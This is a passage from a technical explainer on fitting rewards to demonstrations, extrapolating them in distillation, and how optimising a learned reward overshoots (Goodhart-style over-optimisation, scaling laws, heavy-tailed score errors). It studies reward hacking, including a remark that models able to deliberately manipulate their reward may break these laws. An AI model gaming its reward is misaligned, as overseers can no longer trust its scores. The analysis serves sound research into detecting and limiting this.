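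Source heterogeneity could explain this, but a simpler explanation for SFT-Demo is that the SFT policy's answers scored higher than the demonstrations on this task, so the classifier learned to prefer the lower-scoring source. SFT-Demo's scores could have fallen even if GPT-4 and GPT-2 had identical styles. Helpful is a fairer test because its demonstrations scored higher than the SFT policy's answers. Sun and van der Schaar plot results for both tasks and report that Init-SFT had the highest scores and win rates.

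The drop for Init-Demo is better evidence of heterogeneity, though still indirect. Sun and van der Schaar infer the cause from the falling scores and don't identify which words or formats the classifier relied on. For example, if the classifier was trained on model answers cut off at 48 tokens and complete demonstrations, it could have separated them by the unfinished last sentence alone. They could test for heterogeneity by having a single model rewrite both sets of answers in the same style and then retraining the classifier. Most of the drop should disappear if heterogeneity caused it.

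Another of their results suggests that the Init-Demo pairing isn't always harmful. They also used it to train the language models with DPO, with demonstrations as the preferred responses and the initial policy's answers as the rejected ones. On both tasks, this worked better than DPO trained on the human comparisons. This is probably because DPO changes the model, which can then pick up GPT-4's substance as well as its style. Best-of-N can only choose among answers that GPT-2 has already written, and the one that looks most like GPT-4's may not be the most sensible.

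### The classifier against the formula

The company could also skip steps 2 and 3 and use the exact log-ratio reward, which an ideal Init-SFT classifier would learn anyway. Sun and van der Schaar note that its average over the answers of any policy $\pi$ is a difference between two KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{SFT}(y|x)-\log\pi_0(y|x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{SFT})$$

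The reward is therefore high for a policy that has moved far from $\pi_0$ while staying close to $\pi_{SFT}$.

The exact log-ratio scored slightly higher than the classifier at every $N$, but the gaps are small compared with the reported uncertainties. At $N=50$, for instance, the scores were 2.383 ± 0.061 and 2.333 ± 0.122. These results show no sign that the classifier gained anything by learning a simpler rule than the log-ratio. The classifier's practical advantage is that it needs less memory. Computing the log-ratio for each answer requires having both language models in memory, which Sun and van der Schaar estimate takes two to three times as much memory as the classifier.

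### Comparison with human preferences

On Harmless, the Init-SFT reward also beat a reward model trained on human comparisons, scoring 2.333 against 2.058 at $N=50$. The score with the human-trained reward stopped improving after about 30 samples. The company, which has no human comparisons, may therefore not need to buy any.

However, the annotators had compared replies from Anthropic's models, while the reward model trained on their comparisons had to rank replies from a fine-tuned GPT-2. The Init-SFT reward was trained on answers from the same policy it was ranking. So the experiment shows that a reward tailored to the language model can beat one trained on other models' text. If the company paid people to compare its own chatbot's answers, the resulting reward might well do better than either.

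### Did the models surpass GPT-4's demonstrations?

With 50 samples, GPT-2 scored 2.333 on Harmless and GPT-4's demonstrations scored 1.704, so by this measure a 2019 model surpassed GPT-4. But SFT alone had already reached 1.785. It could exceed the demonstrations partly because GPT-4's filter also blocked some of the harmful queries in the test set, as Sun and van der Schaar note. The demonstrations' average may therefore understate how well GPT-4 handles the queries it does answer.

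Beating the demonstrations on Harmless is also a limited achievement because a dangerous request has few suitable responses. A small model that learns to decline politely can do well with little knowledge. Useful answers to ordinary questions vary far more, and on Helpful, SFT fell short of the demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar report that selection with the Init-SFT reward took Gemma past them. If so, the reward improved on imitation alone. But the gold reward model for this task is built on Gemma 2B, the model they tested, and may share some of its weaknesses.

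In both tasks, "surpassing" means averaging higher than the demonstrations, and it depends on generating many answers for each one the customer sees. GPT-2 needed 50 attempts per prompt to reach 2.333, while a single answer from the same model averaged 1.785.

The same applies to their comparison with SPIN, which they added after an earlier submission was rejected, despite four favourable reviews, for not comparing the method with SPIN thoroughly enough. SPIN treats the demonstrations as better than the model's own answers in every round, so they argue that it can at best match the demonstrator. Over three rounds on Harmless it scored 1.753, 1.747 and 1.769. They conclude that SPIN does not surpass the demonstrations, but all three scores are above the demonstrations' 1.704. SPIN did fail to improve on the SFT policy, which scored 1.785. This small drop fits their argument, because pulling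 a model towards the demonstrations should make it slightly worse if it has already surpassed them. Still, SPIN's scores come from a model without best-of-N selection, so they are most naturally compared with the SFT policy's score. A fair test against 2.333 would let a reward model choose among 50 of SPIN's answers too.

### What GPT-4 preferred

GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with their order reversed the second time. A response won only if GPT-4 chose it both times, and any other result was a tie. These are the results for answers selected with the Init-SFT reward:

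| Task | Compared with | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | SFT policy, no selection | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmless | Selection by human-trained reward | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpful | SFT policy, no selection | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpful | Selection by human-trained reward | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024), the workshop version of the study, gives the same figures. The gains over SFT are large, especially on Helpful. The two rewards are about equally good overall, with the Init-SFT reward ahead on Harmless and the human-trained one slightly ahead on Helpful. None of the comparisons includes the demonstrations, so the gold reward models' scores are the only evidence for the claim that the models surpassed their demonstrator.

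GPT-4, the judge, also wrote the demonstrations, and it may favour text that resembles its own. In the comparison with SFT, both answers come from the same fine-tuned model, so both contain much of GPT-4's style. But the Init-SFT reward gives higher scores to whatever SFT changed, and SFT made the model more like GPT-4. The human-trained reward doesn't do this, so Init-SFT's 42.2% to 22.7% lead over it on Harmless is the result this bias is most likely to have inflated. Init-SFT also led there under the gold reward model, so bias is less likely to explain the whole lead.

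It is also unclear how hard Sun and van der Schaar optimised the reward in this test. They describe it as a stress test at about 10 nats of KL divergence from the SFT policy, but don't give the number of samples per prompt, $N$. The largest value they mention is 1,000, in a note on running times. Under the bound from Beirami and colleagues, the divergence is at most 2.9 nats for 50 samples and 5.9 nats for 1,000, and reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000.

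The running time also makes 60,000 samples implausible. Best-of-1,000 took a reported 46 to 50 hours, so 60,000 samples would have taken about four months at the same speed. A mix-up of units may explain the discrepancy, since the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is 9.97, which would be in bits. If $N$ was 1,000, the test was still much harder than best-of-50, but it went little more than half as far as the paper suggests.

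All the results in their tables for the Init-SFT reward come from best-of-N selection. They write in an appendix that their rewards perform well "regardless of policy optimization methods", but these tables don't show how a language model trained against the Init-SFT reward would perform. Best-of-N can only return answers that the SFT policy already generates, which limits the harm a faulty reward can do. Reinforcement learning can make rare kinds of answers common, including those that the classifier scores too highly.

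### Other evidence on which samples to compare

Several other studies support learning a reward from demonstrations, with larger models than these. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) reports better results than SFT and SPIN when training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise posts and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to hold conversations. ChatGPT judged the win rates, and the method also did better on standard benchmarks. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) cite recent findings that demonstrations can outperform pairwise preference data. They also warn that safety datasets over-represent common hazards. The Harmless demonstrations may have a related problem, because GPT-4's filter removed about 40% of the training prompts, presumably including many of the most dangerous.

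These findings concern whether to use demonstrations at all. The evidence on which samples to compare is more mixed. Li and colleagues fitted a reward by maximum likelihood, using demonstrations as the better sample in each comparison, and the policy they trained on it still scored higher than SFT. That seems to contradict the failure of Init-Demo, but their experiment differed in ways that should help. They trained the policy instead of selecting from its answers, as in the DPO experiment, and a penalty limited how far it could drift. They also selected their demonstrations with a separate reward model.

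DITTO also ranks demonstrations above the model's own responses, but its goal was to make the model write like a particular author. The model should therefore learn the author's favourite verbs and formats, so this comparison suits DITTO even though it causes trouble for a helpfulness reward. The broadband company might also want its model to copy some of the agent's habits, if customers like the agent's manner, but it can't use a classifier to find out which ones are worth keeping.

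Init-SFT follows the principle that both responses in a pair should come from similar models. Geng and colleagues' success with pairs from two sizes of the same model family supports this. Neither response came from the model they were training, so close similarity between the two responses may matter more than similarity to that model. But they didn't test pairs from unrelated models as a control for style, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

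*Beyond Imitation* found that a checkpoint from halfway through SFT worked better as the worse side of the pair than earlier checkpoints did, which is a reason to change that side. A halfway checkpoint has already learned the habits that are easiest to copy, such as the "Sam" signature, so these largely cancel out of the comparison. The remaining difference is what the model learned later, which may include more of the agent's skill but also more memorised detail, particularly if the company trains for many passes over the same answers.

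The size of the language model should matter too. GPT-2 could copy only part of GPT-4's style, which left plenty for an Init-Demo classifier to detect. A much more capable model would reproduce the demonstrator's phrasing more closely, so the initial difference between Init-Demo and Init-SFT should shrink. If SFT reproduced the demonstrator perfectly, the two pairings would give the same reward, and it would include all of the demonstrator's habits.

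## What extrapolation does to the model's probabilities

With a log-ratio reward, the company can calculate what optimisation will do to its chatbot before running it. The KL-penalised objective has the solution $\pi^*\propto\pi_{ref}\exp(r/\beta)$. If the initial policy is the reference model and the reward is $r=\log(\pi_D/\pi_0)$, this becomes

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_D(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\Big)=\pi_0(y|x)\Big(\frac{\pi_D(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\Big)^{\lambda},\qquad\lambda=\frac{1}{\beta}$$

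The exponent $\lambda$ is the extrapolation factor. At $\lambda=0$ the policy stays at $\pi_0$. At $\lambda=1$ the two copies of $\pi_0$ cancel, leaving the demonstrator's policy $\pi_D$. Values above 1 continue the change from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_D$ past the demonstrator. If the demonstrator gives some answer twice as often as $\pi_0$ does, $\lambda=1$ doubles its probability and $\lambda=3$ multiplies it by eight, before rescaling. The company sets $\lambda$ through the KL penalty $\beta$, so $\beta=1$ gives imitation ($\lambda=1$) and $\beta=0.5$ gives $\lambda=2$.

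### Good answers first, then the signature phrase

Suppose every answer is poor, good, or poor with a signature phrase such as "Happy surfing!". The agent gives good answers more often than $\pi_0$ does, and also uses the phrase twice as often.

| $\lambda$ | Poor | Good | Poor with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 50.0% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 (demonstrator) | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% |
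| 2 | 15.5% | 82.8% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 92.8% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 72.8% | 27.2% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 6.8% | 93.2% |

The ratio of $\pi_D$ to $\pi_0$ is 0.6 for plain poor answers, 1.39 for good ones and 2 for poor ones with the phrase. As $\lambda$ increases, probability at first moves mainly from plain poor answers to good ones, because poor answers with the phrase are still too rare to matter. The share of good answers peaks at about 93% near $\lambda=4.5$, well above the agent's 69%. By then few plain poor answers remain, and the share of poor answers with the phrase keeps growing fastest because their ratio is highest. The share of good answers falls back to 69% at about $\lambda=10.5$, and poor answers with the phrase become more likely than good ones at about $\lambda=12.7$.

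The same reward can therefore take the chatbot past its demonstrator and then, as $\lambda$ increases, make it far worse. The average reward doesn't show this decline, because it rises throughout, from 0.08 at $\lambda=1$ to 0.32 at 4 and 0.67 at 20. Rarity gives limited protection, since a phrase ten times rarer in both sources would still become more likely than the good answers at about $\lambda=19$. Best-of-N can fail in the same way, as it did with the agent's regional phrases.

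### Answers with equal ratios

For any two answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(a|x)}{\pi_\lambda(b|x)}=\frac{\pi_0(a|x)}{\pi_0(b|x)}\left(\frac{\pi_D(a|x)/\pi_0(a|x)}{\pi_D(b|x)/\pi_0(b|x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

If the demonstrator raises both by the same factor, the bracket equals 1 and $\lambda$ has no effect on their relative shares. In the earlier router example, the agent was three times as likely as $\pi_0$ to give complete steps, whether or not the link worked, so working links stay four times as common as dead ones at every $\lambda$. Extrapolation removes the generic and irrelevant answers, so the share of dead links rises from 15% towards 20%.

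### Starting from the SFT policy

The tailored reward compares the SFT policy with the initial policy. If the company optimises it starting from $\pi_{SFT}$, with the KL penalty also measured from $\pi_{SFT}$, the optimum is

$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{SFT}(y|x)\Big(\frac{\pi_{SFT}(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}=\pi_0(y|x)\Big(\frac{\pi_{SFT}(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\Big)^{1+1/\beta}$$

This is the same formula with $\pi_{SFT}$ in place of the demonstrator and $\lambda=1+1/\beta$. Since $\beta$ is positive, $\lambda$ is always above 1, so any optimisation goes past imitation. A penalty of $\beta=1$ gives $\lambda=2$, and $\beta=0.1$ gives $\lambda=11$, which would be well past the peak in the example above.

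However, the chatbot can go past $\pi_{SFT}$ without going past the agent. Suppose SFT took the model only halfway to the agent, so that $\pi_{SFT}\propto\pi_0(\pi_D/\pi_0)^{0.5}$. Extrapolation then raises $\pi_D/\pi_0$ to the power $0.5(1+1/\beta)$, so at $\beta=1$ the chatbot only matches the agent. Real fine-tuning won't follow this path exactly, because it copies some habits sooner than others.

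### Distillation as the case λ = 1

When the demonstrator is a language model, the developer can use its probabilities directly. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model (the demonstrator) reports how likely it would have been to write each token. Training then minimises the reverse KL from student to teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this is already a form of reinforcement learning with a log-ratio reward. Adding and subtracting $\log\pi_{ref}$ gives

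$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_D)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_D(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})$$

The reward and the penalty have equal weight, so $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=1$. The reference model can be anything, because it cancels.

Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by $\lambda$ and call the method generalised on-policy distillation, or ExOPD when $\lambda>1$. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and both the teacher and the current student give it 0.2. Ordinary distillation would stop adjusting the token's probability, but at $\lambda=1.25$ ExOPD adds a reward of $0.25\log 2$, or 0.17, and keeps raising it.

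In practice, training credits each token only with its own log-ratio, not with its effect on later tokens. This has the same optimum as the formula for whole answers at $\lambda=1$, but the optima can differ at other values of $\lambda$.

ExOPD needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, not just samples of the teacher's writing, so a human agent can't be the teacher. The broadband company could use $\pi_{SFT}$ as the teacher instead, but that would bring back the tailored reward, and the student would be extrapolating from an imitation of the agent.

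### When students beat their teachers

Yang and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning on 57,000 mathematics problems and another on 25,000 programming tasks. These two copies were the teachers, and the original model was both the student and the reference. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems and three programming benchmarks.

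| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Specialist teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| One teacher, $\lambda=1$ | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| One teacher, $\lambda=1.25$ | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| Both teachers, $\lambda=1$ | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Both teachers, $\lambda=1.25$ | 47.7 | 62.0 |

Ordinary distillation roughly matched the teachers, as the theory predicts, and ExOPD beat them by one or two points. Yang and colleagues picked $\lambda=1.25$ after seeing single-teacher results on these same benchmarks, which may have slightly inflated ExOPD's scores.

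One possible explanation is that the teachers' training ended too early. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score only to 46.9, while ExOPD reached 48.0 in 50 steps. But when Yang and colleagues trained both teachers for 1,200 steps, the single-teacher lead in mathematics shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3. This fits the argument that a near-optimal demonstrator leaves little room for improvement. The lead in code, however, grew slightly, from 0.9 to 1.2.

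Students did not beat a much larger teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 59.7 in mathematics. With ExOPD, students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 25.4 and 45.3, two to three points higher than with ordinary distillation. The only teachers that students beat had started as copies of those students.

When the teacher is larger than the student, the choice of reference model also matters, because the reference no longer cancels once $\lambda$ differs from 1. If the reference is the small student, the log-ratio includes every difference between a large model and a small one. If it is the teacher before its reinforcement learning, the log-ratio isolates what that training changed. Comparing $\pi_{SFT}$ with $\pi_0$ avoids source heterogeneity in the same way. When Yang and colleagues distilled their 4-billion-parameter specialists into a 1.7-billion-parameter student,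 the teacher's earlier version consistently worked better as the reference. However, using it takes more compute, and many developers don't release the earlier version of a model.

At $\lambda=1.5$, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Answers also grew longer as $\lambda$ rose. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was optimising for a few tokens with very high log-ratios, as in the signature phrase example, and that the reward may favour length.

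### Later tests of ExOPD

Three later papers used ExOPD at $\lambda=1.25$ as a baseline. *REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a replication, with the same student model and training data as Yang and colleagues. Its mathematics teacher's scores match those of their teacher on all four competitions, so it may well be the same model. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) and *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested only mathematics, mostly with teachers much larger than the students. The benchmarks differ between papers, so scores are comparable only within a row.

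| Source | Teacher → student | Teacher | Distillation | ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Ma and colleagues | 4B → 4B, mathematics | 46.0 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| Sun, Ma and colleagues | 4B → 4B, code | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.7 |
| Fang, Wang and Pei | 8B → 4B | 77.8 | 27.6 | 32.1 |
| Fang, Wang and Pei | 4B → 1.7B | 34.7 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Fang, Wang and Pei | 30B → 8B | 78.4 | 38.9 | 33.8 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | 4B → 1.7B | 62.0 | 42.9 | 47.1 |
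| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | 30B → 1.7B | 73.8 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | MiMo 7B → 1.7B | 70.2 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | 30B → 4B | 73.8 | 62.8 | 67.1 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | 30B → 8B | 73.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 |

ExOPD beat ordinary distillation in seven of the ten tests and beat the teacher in one. The gain over the mathematics teacher held up, but the gain over the code teacher did not. A student that learned from both teachers also scored below the code teacher, at 62.9. The highest code score was 63.6, at $\lambda=1.5$, which matched the teacher. All three papers propose rival methods, so the researchers had little reason to tune ExOPD for its best results. Fang, Wang and Pei did try other values of $\lambda$ in their first setting, where $\lambda=2$ scored 23.3, worse than no extrapolation.

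### Which differences extrapolation amplifies

The teacher that did the most harm under ExOPD, MiMo, was the only one from a different model family than its student. Fang, Zhong and colleagues measured where teachers and students disagree, though mainly with a Qwen3 teacher. The average gap in log-probability was 1.23 nats on tokens for discourse wording, answer labels and formatting, compared with 0.35 on mathematical tokens. ExOPD multiplies these gaps, so on average it pushes harder on a style token than on a mathematical one. Mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, so they still made up more of the total gap, which may be why extrapolation often helps. A teacher from another family might differ even more in style, but the paper doesn't test whether this caused the MiMo result.

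A reward that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong on rare tokens. Fang, Wang and Pei prove this for any fixed amount of extrapolation. Suppose the teacher uses a token one time in a thousand, and the log-ratio overrates it by 6.9 nats compared with the alternatives. The mean squared error, weighted by how often the teacher uses each token, is only about 0.05. Yet at $\lambda=2$ the error alone raises the token's probability to one half.

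The ratio can also be accurate and still huge, when the demonstrator has a habit that the student lacks. A modest $\lambda$ can then turn an occasional fault of the demonstrator into the chatbot's usual behaviour. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their answers, a mistake that their students almost never made. If a student makes this mistake 0.1% of the time, the formula raises that to 50% at $\lambda=1.25$ and 69% at $\lambda=1.4$.

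Most students never reached the error rate that the formula predicts. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the error rate by less than 0.05 percentage points in 42 training steps, because a student gets very little training on a choice it hardly ever makes. Even $\lambda=1.4$ left most students unchanged. In the smallest student, though, the error rate rose by an average of 23.6 percentage points, to more than the teacher's 22%. The confidence interval ran from 0 to 70 points, so the outcome evidently varied a lot between runs. Students that already made the mistake occasionally did reach the predicted rate. Slow learning seems to delay the problem more than prevent it, since some runs learned the error over 210 steps even at $\lambda=1$.

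The follow-up methods try to extrapolate more selectively. Sun, Ma and colleagues reduce the extra reward on tokens where the student and teacher still disagree. Their student scored 47.7 in mathematics and matched the teacher in code. Without the reduction, it scored 43.4 in mathematics, below ordinary distillation. Fang, Wang and Pei cap how far the target may move from the teacher at each token. They also combine two directions, the change that post-training made to the teacher and the gap between teacher and student. Their student scored 47.2, compared with 32.1 for ExOPD, but the teacher scored 77.8. Without the cap, their student scored 43.3.

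Only Fang, Zhong and colleagues report a student with a higher average score than a much larger teacher. Their 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1, compared with 73.8 for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. Their method extrapolates the student's own change since pretraining and uses the teacher only to decide which parts of that change to reinforce. When they removed this selection step in a test with a smaller student, the student's answers shrank to 5 to 13 tokens and it scored zero on every benchmark.

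### Extrapolating the weights instead

A developer can also extrapolate without a reward or any further training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, take a model's weights before and after a stage of training, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, and continue in the same direction:

$$\theta_2=\theta_1+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

If a model's logits changed in exact proportion to its weights, extrapolating the weights would multiply each token's probability by $(\pi_1/\pi_0)^\alpha$, before rescaling. This is reward extrapolation applied to each token, with $\lambda=1+\alpha$. In a real network, the two methods match approximately at best, and only for small weight changes.

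Zheng and colleagues justify the method with a first-order approximation. Let $\Omega(\theta)$ be the quality of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\Delta\theta=\theta_1-\theta_0$. Then

$$\Omega(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)\approx\Omega(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

A small extrapolation step helps if quality was still rising in that direction when training stopped. They think this is common, partly because the KL penalty limits how far training moves the model.

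Zheng and colleagues tested twelve open models that had gone through SFT and then preference training, using a separate reward model to choose $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline. Extrapolation raised the win rate of all twelve models by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points after correcting for answer length. The largest uncorrected gain was 10.1 points, but the correction reduced it to 2.4, so much of that model's apparent improvement probably came from longer answers. They warn that the method amplifies any length bias the model has learned.

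Extrapolation could also make up for a shortage of training data. It raised the score of a model trained on 20% of the preference data from 12.9% to 21.3%, while a model trained on all the data scored 17.3%. With 40% of the data, extrapolation reached only 16.6%, so more training does not always give a better direction to extrapolate in. All of these experiments extrapolate the change made by preference training, whereas the broadband company would extrapolate the change from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_{SFT}$.

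Yang and colleagues compared weight extrapolation with ExOPD. With a single teacher, weight extrapolation scored 45.8 in mathematics and 61.0 in code, just below the teachers. When they averaged the two specialists' weights and extrapolated from the original model, the resulting model scored a point below the mathematics teacher in mathematics, but its 62.6 in code was above ExOPD's 62.0.

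## How optimising a fixed reward goes wrong, and what limits the damage

Optimising even an exact log-ratio eventually fills the chatbot's answers with a signature phrase. A fitted reward model adds its own errors, and optimisation amplifies those too.

Every learned reward has this weakness, but it is especially serious for one fitted to demonstrations. The training labels record who wrote each answer, so any feature that reveals the author can raise the score. The training data contains no answers better than the agent's, so it provides no evidence of when adding more of a good quality stops improving an answer. Optimisation also moves the chatbot towards answers that are rare in the training data. Suppose the company trains its classifier on 10,000 answers from $\pi_{SFT}$, then sends customers the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers to each question. The selected answers typically come from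 the top 0.1% of the model's answers, but only about ten of the training answers fall in that range, each to a different question.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's laws

Measuring the damage requires knowing the true quality of many answers, which would be very expensive to get from human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 against these smaller models and used the gold scores to measure how the quality of the answers changed.

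Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where the KL divergence runs from the optimised policy to the one it started from. The average gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{RL}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The score starts at 0 and is measured in standard deviations of gold scores. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the optimisation method ($\beta$ here is not the KL penalty). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. It then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

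Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}N}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad d^*_{RL}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

The table applies the best-of-$N$ law with made-up coefficients, $\alpha=1$ and two values of $\beta$.

| Samples | KL (nats) | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
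| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

With $\beta=0.25$, quality peaks at about 150 samples and then declines slowly. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak score but moves the peak to 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. With a reward model that good, the company couldn't afford nearly enough samples for best-of-$N$ to start lowering quality.

Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the quality predicted by its law peaks at 7.4 nats and falls back to its starting value at 55 nats. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats. The peak's location depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a small error in the estimated coefficients produces a large error in the predicted stopping point.

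These laws describe averages, and results for a single question can be erratic. One of the GPT-3 models was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers and a tornado highest among 100. Between those two answers, the reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$, so quality held up for longer. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from the same reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started out better, but quality peaked at almost the same KL for both.

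Gao and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ reflects ordinary noise in the reward model, which reduces the benefit of optimisation without reversing it. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to answers unlike the training data, where the rules the reward model learned no longer hold. They also warn that the laws may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate their reward, which theirs could not.

### What newer work finds

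In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3-based reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They measured how the highest gold score depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, a relationship Gao and colleagues had not described neatly. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels. Returns diminish quickly, since 500 times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The formula still fitted well when about a third of the labels were wrong. However, they found each peak using the gold scores, which a real developer doesn't have, and they tested best-of-$N$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, not reinforcement learning.

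Over-optimisation can also start at the second sample or not appear at all. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. One reward model did best with two samples and lost 6 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others reduced accuracy as soon as they had two answers to choose from. One of these had 340 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent the problem. But choosing from 32 answers is mild optimisation, at most 2.5 nats, so these results are weak evidence about what happens at 10 nats.

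*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, show a similar decline at high KL. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained this way over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

All of these reward models learned from comparisons of quality, so their coefficients don't apply to the broadband company's reward. The dependence on $M$ doesn't transfer either. The company can generate a million pairs of answers from $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{SFT}$, but each label records only which model wrote which answer. Extra pairs make the classifier a more accurate estimate of the log-ratio, including the part that favours dead links. The arithmetic of selecting by an imperfect score does carry over, because it doesn't depend on how the score was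 trained.

### When quality falls and when it only levels off

Suppose that answer quality and the reward model's score both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. The reward model then ranks two random answers correctly two thirds of the time, and an answer's expected quality is half its score, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The highest of 50 scores averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-50 improves quality by about 1.1 standard deviations, and best-of-1,000 improves it by 1.6. More samples never lower the expected quality, but the score overstates the improvement. If the score is quality plus independent error, the error must have three times the variance of quality to give this correlation, so only a quarter of the gain in score is a gain in quality.

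Suppose the scoring now has a fault, so that one answer in a thousand contains something that adds a huge random amount to its score. These answers are of average quality, but whenever one is among the candidates, it is selected because it has the highest score.

| Samples | Gain without the fault | Gain with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| 150 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
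| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 1.84 | 0.01 |

The fault barely affects the score on an ordinary accuracy test, because only about one pair in 500 includes an affected answer. It does little harm at 50 samples but removes nearly all the gain at 5,000.

Gui and colleagues use an identity that covers both cases. Let $Q(u)$ be the average quality of answers at quantile $u$ of the scores, so that $Q(0.99)$ is the quality of answers that outscore 99% of the others. The average quality of the best of $N$ is

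$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The weight $Nu^{N-1}$ concentrates near $u=1$ as $N$ grows. At $N=64$, nearly half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Best-of-$N$ can therefore get worse with more samples only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. A decrease confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until $N$ approaches 1,000.

Whether $Q$ turns down depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 11 is about 36,000 times rarer than an error of 10. High quality is then the likelier explanation for an extreme score. Under a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, each extra point of error is always 2.7 times rarer, so an extreme score carries some information about quality but no more than a fairly high one. A heavy-tailed distribution thins out more slowly than any exponential. Under Student's $t$ distribution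 with three degrees of freedom, an error of 11 is only 1.4 times rarer than one of 10, and an extreme score reveals almost nothing about quality. Gui and colleagues prove what follows when quality has an upper limit:

| Error in the score | Average quality as N grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, independent of quality | Rises to the best possible |
| Laplace, independent of quality | Levels off above the average |
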